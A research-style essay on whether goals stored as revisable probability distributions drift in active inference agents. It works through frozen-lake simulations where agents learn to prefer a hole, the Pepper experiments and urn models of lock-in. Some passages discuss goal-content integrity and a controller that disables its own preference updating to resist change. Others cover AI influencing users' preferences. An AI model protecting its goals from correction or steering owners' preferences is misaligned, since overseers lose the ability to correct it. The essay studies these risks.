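# Do goals held as revisable beliefs drift in AI systems that keep learning?

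## Goals held as beliefs: the terms and the two opposing arguments

Value drift is a lasting change in what an agent pursues that was not chosen by anyone entitled to direct the agent. It might happen in any AI system that keeps learning after release. The risk seems most direct when the system stores its goal in the same form as its beliefs, because whatever revises the beliefs may also revise the goal. Much of the work on such systems is in active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience in which an agent perceives, learns and acts by reducing the mismatch between what it expects and what it observes. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) lists many applications, including eye movements, reading, addictive choice and the video game Doom.

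Two arguments about these agents reach opposite conclusions. The first is that an agent whose goal is a revisable belief will come to want whatever it happens to experience. The second is that a capable agent will protect its current goal. Judging either argument requires some knowledge of how the agents store a goal and plan with it.

### Two ways to store a goal

A standard goal-directed agent, the kind used for comparison in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020), has two separate parts. Its world model gives the probabilities of the states that may follow each action in each state. Its reward function gives each state a number. The agent looks for the actions with the highest expected total reward. Experience can correct the world model, as when the agent learns that ice is slippery and plans around it, but the reward function stays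 the same. Sometimes the agent must also learn the rewards, but these are numbers that the designer or the environment has already set.

An active inference agent has no separate reward function. Its goal is part of its probabilistic model, in the form of a distribution over outcomes or states called the prior preferences. The agent acts to bring about whatever this distribution makes highly probable. In this literature, a "belief" is a probability distribution over some variable, not a statement that the agent would assent to. Wanting a warm room means giving warm rooms a high probability in advance and then acting to make that prediction come true. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, use the example of body temperature. A reading of 35 °C is "surprising" in the technical sense because it is improbable under the distribution that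 the body works to maintain, and this gives the person a motive to change it. They add that researchers usually think of a reward as a property of the environment, and therefore static, whereas a preference belongs to the agent and can change over time.

The two formats translate into each other. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, do it with the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their total:

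P(o) = exp U(o) / Σ exp U(o′)

Here U(o) is the utility of outcome o, P(o) is its preference probability, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. Their test environment is a small frozen lake on which the agent should fetch a Frisbee and stay out of a hole. They give the Frisbee a utility of +4 and the hole −4. With plain ice at 0, the conversion comes out like this:

| Outcome | Utility | Preference probability | Probability if all utilities are a quarter as large |
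|---|---|---|---|
| Frisbee | +4 | 98.2% | 66.5% |
| Plain ice | 0 | 1.8% | 24.5% |
| Hole | −4 | 0.03% | 9.0% |

In the original version, the Frisbee is about 3,000 times as probable as the hole (e to the power 8). Adding the same constant to all three utilities would change nothing, since only the differences count. Dividing all three by four would keep their order but make the goal much weaker. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues write the scale of the utilities as a parameter, β, which measures how strongly the agent is drawn to the most rewarding states. As β grows without limit, all the probability moves onto those states.

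The agent ranks its possible plans by expected free energy, and a lower score is better:

G(π) = KL[ Q(o|π) ‖ P(o) ] + E[ H( P(o|s) ) ]

In this formula, π is a plan, Q(o|π) is the agent's forecast of the outcomes if it follows the plan, and P(o) is the preference distribution. The first term, risk, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and it is zero when the forecast matches the preferences. The second term, ambiguity, is the average uncertainty about what the agent will observe in the states (s) that the plan leads to, and it steers the agent toward states where observations are informative. If the agent is still learning how its world works, the formula has further terms that lower the score of any plan likely to improve the agent's model. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025)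 calls these terms novelty.

Suppose that each state on the lake produces one definite observation and that the agent already knows its way around. Plans then differ only in their risk, where lower is better. With the original utilities, a plan certain to reach the Frisbee scores 0.02, one certain to end on plain ice scores 4.02, and one certain to end in the hole scores 8.02. A plan with even chances of Frisbee and hole scores 3.33. A reward maximiser would be indifferent between that gamble and the plain ice, since both have an expected utility of zero. The active inference agent prefers the gamble, because the divergence is also lower when a plan leaves more than one outcome open.

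So matching a distribution is not quite the same as maximising a reward, even after the translation. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues prove that, with very sharp preferences and a known environment, the standard scheme is guaranteed to pick the reward-maximising action only when it plans a single step ahead. A recursive version called sophisticated inference extends the guarantee to any finite number of steps.

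Writing a goal as a probability distribution does not by itself make the goal drift. When Sajid and colleagues gave matching goals to an active inference agent and to a Bayesian reinforcement learner, which keeps a separate reward function, the two averaged 99.5 and 99.8 points out of 100 on the lake. Drift depends on whether the designer adds a rule that updates the preferences, and the probabilistic format makes such a rule very easy to add.

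### The drift argument

The simplest such rule is counting. The agent keeps a pseudo-count for each outcome and adds to it whenever that outcome occurs. An outcome's share of the total is its preference probability. (The pseudo-counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over distributions.) Given a rule of this sort, the argument for drift runs as follows:

1. The agent stores its preferences as a probability distribution, in the same form as its beliefs.
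2. The agent updates its beliefs, preferences included, on what it observes.
3. What the agent observes depends on its own conduct and on its surroundings.
4. So the agent's preferences move toward what it experiences.

Suppose a heating controller starts with pseudo-counts of 8 for mild evenings, 1 for cold and 1 for hot, so it prefers mild at 80%. Then the boiler breaks, and thirty cold evenings raise the count for cold to 31 out of 40, or 78%, while mild falls to 20%. When somebody repairs the boiler, the controller will use it to keep the house cold. Sajid and colleagues simulated a very similar case, in which an agent learned to seek out a hole in the ice.

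A designer can make premise 1 false by keeping the reward function outside the part of the system that learns. Premise 2 is even easier to make false, and designers of active inference agents normally do so. Torresan and colleagues write that the designer has to specify the preference distribution in advance because these agents generally cannot learn what they should do. Their paper cites only a couple of exceptions. The lake agent with utilities of +4 and −4 also had fixed preferences.

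A designer can also take a halfway position by letting preferences update, but on evidence from outside the agent's own experience. Murray-Smith and colleagues point to work in which an agent learns its preferences from an expert's simulated behaviour. A designer can do little about premise 3 itself, because acting changes what an agent sees. But if the evidence about the goal comes from an expert, premise 3 no longer leads to the conclusion.

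A cold evening is good evidence that the boiler has broken, but it is much less clear why it should also be evidence that cold evenings are desirable, as accepting premise 2 in full would require. Sajid and colleagues answer that the outcomes an agent can reach are the ones that underwrite its viability in that environment. They count an agent as successful if it learns a consistent set of behaviours and then maintains it. That standard is reasonable for a model of an organism settling into a niche, but bad for a controller that somebody bought to heat a house.

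The argument also gives the direction in which preferences move but not the speed, so it doesn't show that such an agent will want whatever it experiences. If the controller had started with counts of 800, 100 and 100, the same thirty cold evenings would have raised its preference for cold only from 10% to under 13%. The direction depends on how often the agent gets what it wants. With the original counts, if the boiler works and all thirty evenings are mild, the preference for mild rises from 80% to 95%. By this argument, drift should therefore occur mainly in agents that begin with weak preferences or keep failing to get what they want. In an agent that mostly succeeds, the same rule strengthens the original goal.

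### Protecting a goal and correcting it

The opposing prediction, called goal-content integrity, is that a capable agent will tend to prevent changes to its final goals. An agent that expects its goals to change can expect to do less for its current goals in the future, which is a loss judged by those current goals. The full argument is about a self-modifying agent's choice of whether to keep its goal.

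Both arguments can be right, because the drift argument concerns how a goal gets updated, while goal-content integrity concerns what an agent plans for. The formula for expected free energy above contains the controller's present preferences but has no term for what the counts will be next month. A controller that plans with that formula will therefore drift without planning to or resisting.

Suppose the designer now has the controller forecast its own future counts and judge the forecast by its present preference for mild evenings. The controller then has a reason to switch off the counting, or to start an electric heater before the cold evenings accumulate. The update rule is the same in both versions, so drift in a simple simulated agent is not evidence against goal protection in a capable one. A designer who relies on an agent to protect its own goal also has to ask whether the agent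 foresees the update.

Corrigibility is an agent's readiness to let its authorised overseers correct, retrain or shut it down. A revisable goal does not by itself make an agent corrigible. If the owner of the drifted controller turns the heating up by hand for one evening, the controller records one mild evening, which its thirty-one counts for cold outweigh. For the correction to work, the controller must give the owner's intervention more weight than it gives the effects of the weather and the boiler, and it must not act to avoid the intervention.

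An imposed change is not value drift if someone entitled to choose it did so. An owner who resets the counts alters the goal at least as much as the broken boiler did, but the owner is entitled to make that change. If nothing could change a controller's counts, its goal would never drift, but its owner could never correct it either.

People also use "goal change" for three events that have little in common:

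- **Learning more about a fixed target.** The controller aims at whatever temperature the owner finds comfortable. It starts with an estimate of 21 °C and, after some complaints, settles on 19 °C. The estimate has changed and the aim has not.
- **Changing the target.** After the winter with the broken boiler, the controller pursues cold rooms, whatever the owner finds comfortable.
- **Changing only the means.** The controller switches from the gas boiler to an electric heater and holds the same temperature.

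It can be hard to tell from an active inference agent's stored numbers alone whether its final goal has changed or only a step toward that goal, because the preference distribution may contain both. Torresan and colleagues study a technique called goal shaping, in which the designer writes a different preference distribution for each time step to lead the agent tile by tile to the far corner of a grid. The final goal stays the same throughout. Murray-Smith and colleagues mention a model of a pointing task whose preferences might switch to a new target once the user has selected the previous one. A changed preference distribution is therefore not enough to establish value drift. One also has to know what the distribution was supposed to represent and who or what changed it.

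Learning about a target seems harmless if the target stays fixed, but what a person wants may change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) builds a formal model in which people's preferences change and the AI system can influence them. It compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that each either tends to permit influence that people would not want or is too averse to risk. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that people partly construct their preferences during interaction, so that there is no fixed target outside the interaction to learn about.

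If the heating controller keeps the house at 17 °C until the owner gets used to it and stops complaining, its estimate of what the owner finds comfortable will be accurate. Its aim has not changed, and by the definition above its values have not drifted, but the owner's preferences have shifted in a way the owner never chose.

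## A grid-world agent that learned to prefer falling into holes

Sajid and colleagues gave the counting rule to active inference agents that started with no goal, and placed them on a small simulated frozen lake. Some learned to seek a Frisbee, and others learned to go and sit in a hole. This seems to be the first clear demonstration that such an agent can acquire a goal its designer would never have chosen, and the simulation is small enough to work through by hand.

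### The lake and the update

The lake is a 3×3 grid, with squares numbered 1 to 9 row by row. The agent starts each episode in the top left corner and can move left, right, up or down. The Frisbee and the hole lie on squares 6 and 8, in either order, and each is three moves from the start. Both squares are absorbing, meaning the agent cannot leave once it enters. An episode lasts at most 15 time steps. The agent scores 100 points if it reaches the Frisbee and nothing otherwise.

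At every time step the agent observes its position and one of three signals: positive at the Frisbee, negative in the hole and neutral on plain ice. The designer labels the signal in the hole "negative", but an agent with flat preferences does not prefer the other two signals to it.

In the runs with preference learning, the agent keeps a pseudo-count for each signal, and each count starts at 1. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, a follow-up from the same group, write the update in this form:

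new count = old count + α × observation

The observation is 1 for the signal that occurred and 0 for the other two, and α is a learning rate. The agent applies the update after each episode. It keeps a separate set of counts for each time step, so it can come to prefer plain ice at step 2 and something else at step 4. It starts on step 1 and needs three moves to reach either special square, so its counts for the first three steps record only ice.

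Suppose α is 1 and the agent falls into the hole in each of its first three episodes. The table shows how its counts for step 4 change. The last two columns give the expected free energy at that step, where lower is better, for a plan certain to reach the hole and for one certain to reach the Frisbee. These values leave out the terms for information.

| Falls so far | Counts (Frisbee, ice, hole) | Preference for hole | Preference for Frisbee | Score of hole plan | Score of Frisbee plan |
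|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 33% | 33% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 3 | 60% | 20% | 0.51 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 4 | 67% | 17% | 0.41 | 1.79 |

After a single fall, the agent has a fairly weak reason to fall into the hole again. Three falls create a gap of about 1.4 between the two plans, whereas the hand-written utilities of +4 and −4 create a gap of 8. At one fall per episode, the agent would need almost 3,000 episodes before its step-4 preference for the hole was as strong as the designer's preference for the Frisbee.

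### Three sets of runs

Sajid and colleagues switched on the learning in stages. They first removed all preferences and let the agent learn only the likelihood, which is the mapping from the agent's situation to what it observes. The likelihood counts all started at 5. With no preferences, the agent chose plans using only the terms that favour informative ones. In the first episode it went right, right and down into square 6, and stayed there. Over the next four episodes it took routes that did not overlap with earlier ones. Across the 15 simulations of this set-up, the agent kept exploring and formed no lasting attachment to square 6 after landing there.

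Next, they fixed the likelihood and let the agent learn its preferences. They ran this set-up 10 times, with two kinds of outcome. When the agent met the hole first, it kept ending up there and learned to prefer it, whereas when it kept getting the Frisbee, it learned to prefer the Frisbee. The accumulated counts showed a strict preference for one or the other at time step 4.

Finally, they let the agent learn both at once, in 10 more simulations. Every location was attractive at first because the agent could learn something there. As the agent learned the lake, that attraction faded and the preference for the hole took over. Curiosity delayed the attachment but didn't prevent it, and after five trials the agent went straight to the hole.

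An agent that goes straight to the hole also stops gathering evidence about the rest of the lake. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) reports a related effect in simulated agents with bodily needs such as hunger and thirst. Their preferences do not accumulate from experience, but a separate rule changes how much weight each need gets. When one of these agents concentrates on a single need, its body passes through fewer states, and its beliefs about the other needs barely change. So preferences affect what evidence an agent gathers even when they are not learned from that evidence. The agent on the frozen lake does learn its preferences from the evidence it gathers, so each affects the other.

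### Why one accident can be enough

At the start, the agent has no preference between the hole and the Frisbee. Finding either one reveals where the other is, so they are also equally informative. Chance therefore determines which one it reaches first. It cannot leave either square once it enters, so it never reaches both in one episode, and the count for the square it missed stays at 1.

This gives the hole an early advantage, but the figures in the table are too small to make the result look inevitable. Active inference agents choose among plans with probabilities proportional to e to the power −G (with the temperature parameter at 1). If the agent compared only the two plans in the table, and only at step 4, one fall would make a second fall twice as likely as a trip to the Frisbee. The agent would still go to the Frisbee a third of the time, and could easily end up preferring it.

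The absorbing squares probably make the difference. In the paper's drawings of the preference-learning runs, the agent stays in the square and keeps observing the same signal until the 15-step limit. If each of those observations adds to the count for its time step, one fall raises the hole's count at each of the twelve steps from 4 to 15. An agent that scores its plans over the whole episode then adds up twelve gaps of 0.69, for a total of 8.3, which makes a second fall about 4,000 times as likely as a trip to the Frisbee.

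A hole that the agent could climb out of would have a much weaker effect. The agent would record one fall, climb out, and perhaps find the Frisbee a few moves later in the same episode. The counting rule would be the same, so how quickly the agent becomes attached to holes depends heavily on the design of the lake.

### The same lake without preference learning

The same paper has agents whose preferences never change. Sajid and colleagues ran each kind for 200 trials of 500 episodes, once with the Frisbee and hole in fixed places and once with the two swapping places five times. These are the average scores out of 100:

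| Agent | Fixed places | Swapping places |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference for the Frisbee | 99.88 | 98.90 |
| No preferences | 50.03 | 50.22 |

The agent with no preferences ends up in the hole about half the time and never develops a preference either way. It starts from the same flat distribution as the preference learners but has no rule for updating it.

The paper gives no average score for the preference learners. If the first square they meet is a coin toss, their average should also be about 50, even though each agent would score close to 0 or close to 100. Someone who saw only the average could not tell a group of indifferent agents from one split between hole-seekers and Frisbee-seekers.

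What an agent learns from a fall depends on which probability distribution the designer leaves open to revision. When the Frisbee and the hole first changed places, at episode 21, the agent with fixed preferences went to the Frisbee's old square and fell into the hole. It inferred that the two had switched, and its performance recovered after a single episode. A preference learner would also count the same fall as evidence that holes are worth seeking, and it could do so without making an error in its calculations.

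The comparison agents that learned a reward function took longer to adjust. After the first swap, the Bayesian reinforcement learner's performance stayed down for about 40 episodes. It took longer to recover from each later swap because it had accumulated more pseudo-counts for the reward's old location.

Fixed preferences don't guarantee that the agent will do what its designer wants. In another test, Sajid and colleagues made the agent dislike the hole but gave it no liking for the Frisbee. Its model allowed for the hole being on square 6 or square 8, so it avoided both, wandered for all 15 moves and scored zero. With a liking for the Frisbee and no dislike of the hole, it scored 99.50. A designer can trace such a mistake to a number somebody set, whereas the hole-seeker's preference depends on the route it happened to take in its early episodes. Another copy of the same program may end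 up with the opposite preference.

### Inferring a preference from one's own conduct

Sajid and colleagues describe preference learning as a kind of self-observation. The agent repeatedly sees itself ending up in the hole and concludes, "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". It then adjusts its behaviour to match. On this view, a preference describes how the agent expects to behave, and its past behaviour is the obvious evidence.

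People sometimes learn about themselves in this way. Someone who notices she has cooked at home every evening for a month may reasonably conclude that she likes cooking, but the conclusion is much weaker if all the restaurants were shut. Behavior is evidence of a preference only to the extent that the preference helped cause it.

The lake agent's first fall is therefore no evidence of a preference. The agent had flat preferences and would have gone to the Frisbee just as readily. The counting rule still adds 1 for the fall, as it would for a deliberate choice.

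The later falls have a different problem. By the third episode the agent enters the hole because it prefers to, but it has that preference because of the earlier falls, so treating the third fall as further support counts the original accident again. A more careful rule might give credit only to outcomes the agent chose over an available alternative that it valued less. This rule would have recorded nothing in the first episode, so the first fall would not have given the hole an advantage. But while conduct can help an agent find out what it already wants, an agent with no preferences has to get its first one from somewhere else. It could never acquire one under this rule, which is presumably why nobody would use the rule for this purpose.

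An agent can also count its own actions without changing its preferences. *A Bayesian Account of Generalist and Specialist Formation* applies the same kind of update to an agent's plans. The agent counts how often it carries out each plan, and the counts become its prior beliefs about which plan it will follow, which gives it something like a habit. If the hole stays on square 6, an agent with a habit of going right, right and down would look just like an agent that wants to be in the hole.

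Swapping the hole and the Frisbee would distinguish the agent with the habit from the hole-seeker. The agent with the habit should keep going to square 6 and find the Frisbee there every time. The hole-seeker should be surprised once, infer that the hole is now on square 8, and go there instead. Sajid and colleagues kept the Frisbee in one place in the preference-learning runs, so the routes alone don't show which kind of agent they had. The evidence that the preference changed comes from how they built the model, whose counts record signals rather than moves.

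The same thought experiment suggests that the hole-seeker would be hard to correct. If a designer swapped the two squares to teach the agent to like Frisbees, the agent would land on the Frisbee once and then learn where the hole had moved. After five falls, the agent has a count of 6 for the hole at step 4, so it would need six episodes with the Frisbee to overtake that count, and it won't seek them out by itself. The designer could reset the counts directly, but that requires access to the agent's internals and a decision about what the agent should want, a decision that preference learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

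### Success by one standard, failure by another

The hole-seeker fails completely by the designer's standard, since it scores zero in every episode that ends in the hole. Sajid and colleagues accept this if the problem is to maximise a reward specified in advance, and write that it is then "clearly undesirable for agents to develop ulterior motives". But their own standard is consistent behaviour, which the hole-seeker meets, and they add that it persists over time.

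The agent does behave consistently. Its persistence is much less impressive, because the simulator puts it back on square 1 after every fall, unharmed and with its counts intact. If falling into the hole destroyed the agent, no hole-seeker would survive to a second episode. The idea that attainable outcomes are the ones that keep an agent viable is plausible where agents that reach bad outcomes die out, but in this simulation they don't.

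Reward functions are hard to write, and a badly specified one can teach an agent to do the wrong thing. Sajid and colleagues ask, for example, whether an agent controlling a thermostat should get a positive reward only for turning on the heating in winter. They argue that active inference bypasses the problem because the agent can learn its preferences by interacting with its environment.

The paper's own hole-seekers are good evidence against that argument, at least for an agent with a job to do. A designer who leaves the preferences blank still gets an agent with a goal, but which goal depends on the layout of the lake and luck in the first episode. To get Frisbee-seekers reliably, the designer would have to arrange for the agent to meet the Frisbee first. Anyone who knows enough to arrange that could specify a preference for the Frisbee instead.

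The experiment is limited evidence about value drift because the agents had no earlier goal to drift from. Their preference for holes does meet two parts of the definition, since nobody chose it for them and it lasted. The paper doesn't include a test of drift, which would start the agent with a preference for the Frisbee, make the Frisbee hard to reach, and count how many times the agent falls before it loses that preference.

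The flat start also means that the runs can't show whether an agent would protect its goal. An agent that is indifferent between holes and Frisbees loses nothing, by its current preferences, when it comes to prefer one of them. In the runs where the agent learned the likelihood and the preferences together, its planning score gave it credit for reducing uncertainty about its own preferences. At the starting counts, that credit was the same for the hole as for the Frisbee.

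The experiment's small scale is another reason for caution. The lake has nine squares and three signals, and the three sets of preference and likelihood runs come to a few dozen simulations. The paper shows typical routes and counts but doesn't report how many agents ended up on each side. Sajid and colleagues present all their simulations as illustrations of the concepts, not as a demonstration of what the concepts imply. The experiment shows that this update rule can produce a stable preference for an outcome the designer regards as failure, but not how often that would happen in a larger world or to an agent that already had preferences.

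### Later work

There seem to be no replications, although Sajid and colleagues released their code. Torresan and colleagues, in a grid-world study from December 2025, mention this kind of preference learning only as an interesting avenue for future research. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) uses the frozen lake again, with a 4×4 grid and two holes whose positions the agent does not know. There are 15 possible layouts, and the agent can scan for information before it moves. The agent learns where the holes are, but its preference for the far corner and its aversion to the holes stay as the designer set them.

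Common software doesn't include the preference update either. The documentation of pymdp, a Python library for active inference, describes a learning function that revises the agent's model of its observations and of how states change, but not its preferences. *Introducing ActiveInference.jl* presented a similar package for the Julia language in January 2025, which learns these and the agent's beliefs about the starting state, but not preferences. Its learning rule multiplies the old counts by a forgetting rate before adding the new observation. The same formula would work for preferences, and connecting it would probably take only a few lines of code. Most people who build these agents seem to have a task in mind, so they have little reason to let the agent revise it.

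*Chaotic Itinerancy in Collective Behaviour Emerging from Active Inference*, from April 2026, is an exception. It models trust and empowerment among participants in theatre workshops, and each agent infers the parameters of its own preferences from experience. The model also assigns a precision, or degree of confidence, to what each agent has learned about them. This extends the idea of preferences as learnable beliefs to a social setting, but the paper does not test whether an agent will learn to prefer a bad outcome.

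The closest extension is still the 2021 follow-up by Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, who call their version of the mechanism Pepper. They replaced the nine-square grid with a 16×16 lake and a three-dimensional room, gave the agent a neural-network model of its surroundings, and let it learn preferences over states as well as outcomes. They also rearranged the environment at regular intervals while the agent was still forming its preferences. They acknowledge that an agent can learn preferences that conflict with its objective goals, and compare this to kleptomania.

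## Learned preferences in changing environments: when they settle and when they keep moving

In Pepper, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues first trained an agent's neural-network model of its surroundings, then froze the network's weights and let the agent act. During this test, only the pseudo-counts that store the agent's preferences could change, so any lasting change in its habits had to come from them.

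Sajid and colleagues tried two versions. In one, the agent counted the signals it received from the tiles, which had four possible values on the lake. In the other, it counted the network's much richer internal states, which had 50 variables with 64 possible values each. Every count started at 1, so the agents began without preferences. The standard game gives 10 points for reaching the goal and deducts a quarter of a point for falling in a hole. Sajid and colleagues removed these rewards and penalties and added a sub-goal tile. The agents could tell the tiles apart, but no external reward favored one over another.

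### Pepper on a changing lake

Sajid and colleagues ran ten agents, each with its own random seed, for 50 episodes of 50 steps. The map either never changed or changed every 40 steps, every 20, every 10 or every step, and they call these settings 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% volatility. The percentages are only labels, and the jump from 75% to 100% is much larger than it sounds, because at 75% the map still stays the same for ten steps at a time.

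They measured exploration by comparing an agent's routes in different episodes, using the Hausdorff distance. This measure takes the distance from each position on one route to the nearest position on the other, and keeps the largest. The standard definition does this in both directions and uses the larger result. Identical routes have a distance of zero. If one route covers the first four squares of a row and another continues to the tenth, the distance is six. A high value means that the agent goes to different places in different episodes, for whatever reason.

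When the lake never changed, agents that learned preferences over states settled in a small patch and stayed there across episodes. In one example, an agent's counts accumulated in a single category. Routes were most varied at a 50% rate of change, where agents tended to take long paths away from their starting point. At 100%, the agents became repetitive again. They learned to prefer two locations and went straight to one or the other, depending on where they started, regardless of how the map changed on the way.

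A purely curious agent can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because it can never learn to predict the static. A lake that changes at every step poses a similar problem, but the preference learners ignored the noise. Sajid and colleagues attribute this to the high variance in the agents' estimates of their own state, though they don't test that explanation separately.

The rise in exploration is harder to interpret. Agents started every episode in the same place on the static lake, but somewhere new each time on the changing lakes. Different starting points produce different routes whatever an agent prefers, so they may account for some of the difference between 0% and the other settings. Sajid and colleagues also ran agents that could not learn preferences, and those too explored more on a volatile lake, because there was more to find out. Volatility can therefore increase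 exploration without preference learning, though preference learning does seem to explain why agents kept returning to the same places.

The agents that counted tile signals also explored more as the lake became more volatile, but they did not clearly go back to repeating themselves at 100% volatility. Volatility had no clear effect on what they learned to prefer. They mostly learned to prefer plain ice because it covers most of the lake, although some came to prefer the sub-goal.

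### Grey walls and short memories

The three-dimensional room had grey walls and a floor of red and green tiles, and the agents saw it as an image of 32 by 32 pixels. In the volatile condition, the floor alternated between its original pattern and a random one. The agents learned to prefer looking at the grey walls, whether they counted states or signals. When an agent started an episode next to a wall, it stayed there.

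Sajid and colleagues give three reasons: preferences for grey walls built up quickly, the room had few possible configurations, and the network predicted them well. It probably also mattered that only the floor changed, so the walls were the most constant thing in the room. They ran only three agents in this environment, so the result shows what can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

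In further runs on the lake with five agents, the researchers removed old counts so that preferences reflected only about the last five episodes. These agents kept exploring, and forgetting let their preferences come and go even on the lake that never changed. In one case there, an agent slowly lost its preference for one category and acquired another. The peak at 50% volatility also disappeared, leaving a slight upward trend.

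Sajid and colleagues warn that Pepper removes "the only clear communication channel" through which a designer can control the agent or set it a task. They consider it inappropriate where someone needs that control, as with autonomous vehicles. They say such uses would require establishing precise preferences under supervision.

### When the environment decides what happens

In this framework, a precise preference is one with large counts behind it. Whether large counts would keep a vehicle's goals in place depends on how long it runs and what determines its observations. Fifty episodes can't show this, but simple arithmetic can help. The illustrative calculations below assume two outcomes, A and B, add 1 to a count at each observation, and leave out exploration except where mentioned.

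Suppose the agent starts with counts of 90 for A and 10 for B, and the environment produces A 20% of the time whatever the agent does. After n observations, its expected preference for A is

(90 + 0.2n) / (100 + n)

This gives 0.55 after 100 observations and 0.27 after 900. The agent starts to prefer B after about 133 observations, and its preference for A converges on 20%, the frequency it experiences. The next table shows the effect of starting with smaller or larger counts in the same proportion.

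| Observations | Starting counts 9 and 1 | Starting counts 90 and 10 | Starting counts 900 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 900 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| 9,900 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Larger starting counts slow the drift but don't change where it ends. Counts ten times as large make the same drift take ten times as long, as does cutting the learning rate from 1 to 0.1. With starting counts of 900 and 100, an agent that makes one observation a day keeps preferring A for more than three and a half years, while one that makes an observation every second switches to B after 22 minutes.

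The drift also slows as observations accumulate, because each new one is a smaller part of the total. So when drift levels off, as it does in some language-model agents, that alone does not show that anything is protecting the goal.

Large counts also slow correction. After 900 observations, the agent that started at 90 and 10 has counts of about 270 and 730. To bring its preference for A back to 90%, someone would have to show it A 6,300 times in a row.

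Preferences learned offline, which Murray-Smith and colleagues mention as a possibility, also fit this case because they move toward the frequencies in the data. The Pepper agents that came to like plain ice were probably close to it too, because they encountered mostly ice wherever they went.

### When preferences determine what happens

Most agents have some influence over what happens to them. Suppose outcomes now occur in proportion to the agent's current preference, so that an agent with a 90% preference for A gets A 90% of the time. This process is Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball at random from an urn containing two colours, then puts it back along with another of the same colour. The balls correspond to the pseudo-counts.

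An active inference agent behaves exactly like this in the simplest case. If it knows its surroundings, a plan certain to produce A has an expected free energy, G, of −ln P(A). The agent weights the plan by e^(−G), which equals P(A), so it chooses A with probability P(A).

With counts of 9 for A and 1 for B, the agent gets A with probability 0.9, which raises its preference for A to 10/11, or B with probability 0.1, which lowers it to 9/11. The weighted average of the two is still 0.9. The same is true at every later step, so the preference doesn't change on average.

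An individual agent's preference does move, and then it settles. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the standard result: the proportion of each colour converges with probability 1, but the value it converges to is random. That value follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting counts. Pemantle comments that people outside probability theory often need a lengthy explanation before they accept this. The distribution gives the following long-run preferences for A:

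| Starting counts | Average | Standard deviation | Agents that end below 80% | Agents that end below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.3% | Practically none |
| 9 and 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 13% | 0.2% |
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 80% | 50% |

Large starting counts are more useful here than when the environment decides, because they limit how far the preference will ever move instead of only delaying the movement. With starting counts of 1 and 1, every long-run preference between 0 and 100% is equally likely, so ten copies of the same program would end up with ten different, stable goals.

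In the urn model, we also can't tell from the record of outcomes alone, however long it is, whether such an agent discovers its preference or makes it up. As Pemantle explains, the sequence of draws has exactly the same statistics as flips of a biased coin, where the bias was set in advance and an observer gradually learns it. An agent learning about a fixed but hidden preference would therefore leave the same record of outcomes as one that had no preference until chance gave it one.

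### When the agent favours its favourite

Now suppose the agent always pursues and gets the outcome it currently prefers. If it starts with counts of 90 for A and 10 for B, its preference for A reaches 95% after 100 observations and 99% after 900, and it never encounters B again. This is lock-in, the state in which further experience hardly changes a learned preference. Large counts make any preference slow to shift, but here the agent also stops having the experiences that could shift it. If it starts with counts of 1 and 1, it has to break the tie at random, and that choice permanently determines its goal.

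A much milder bias toward the favourite has the same result in the end. Suppose the chance of each outcome is proportional to its preference probability raised to some power:

| Power | Chance of getting A when the preference for A is 90% | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | The preference goes to 50% |
| 1 | 90% | The preference settles at a random value |
| 2 | 98.8% | The agent gets only A or only B |

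Pemantle reports this threshold in a model of nerve cells that compete to grow. When the power is above 1, a single cell eventually does all the growing, while below 1 the cells even out. The economist W. Brian Arthur used powers above 1 to explain how one technology can take over a market, and Pemantle notes that an inferior technology can win this way with enough early luck.

The agent that learned to seek out a hole was in effect using a power of 12, because it added up the same score over twelve time steps. Pepper seems to be on the same side of the threshold. It samples a preference at random from its Dirichlet distribution and takes the plan that scores best against it. With counts of 2 and 1, the sample favours A 75% of the time, more than A's two-thirds share. With counts of 9 and 1, it favours A 99.8% of the time. This fits how the agents settled when the lake was static.

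Exploration works against lock-in because it exposes an agent to outcomes it does not prefer. In theory, very little exploration should be enough. Pemantle describes Friedman's urn, in which each draw adds balls of both colours. Even if every draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other, the urn ends up evenly split.

This can happen far too slowly to matter in practice. For example, an agent might start with counts of 90 for A and 10 for B and choose in proportion to its preferences, except that 10% of the time it picks A or B at random. Its preference for A will eventually fall from 90% to 50%, but reaching the halfway point of 70% takes about 100,000 observations. If it picks at random only 1% of the time, reaching 70% takes about 10^32 observations.

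Exploration does even less to change the preference of an agent that otherwise always picks its favourite. If 10% of its choices are random, it gets its favourite 95% of the time, and its preference settles near 95% without ever reversing. In active inference, the motive to explore also fades once the agent knows its surroundings, unless they keep changing. An accidental preference is therefore most likely to become permanent in a static environment.

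### Forgetting

Forgetting old observations seems like a way to prevent lock-in. An agent could multiply all its counts by 0.99 before adding each new observation. If its counts start at 90 and 10, the total loses one unit and gains one at each step, so it stays at 100 and each new observation always makes up 1% of it.

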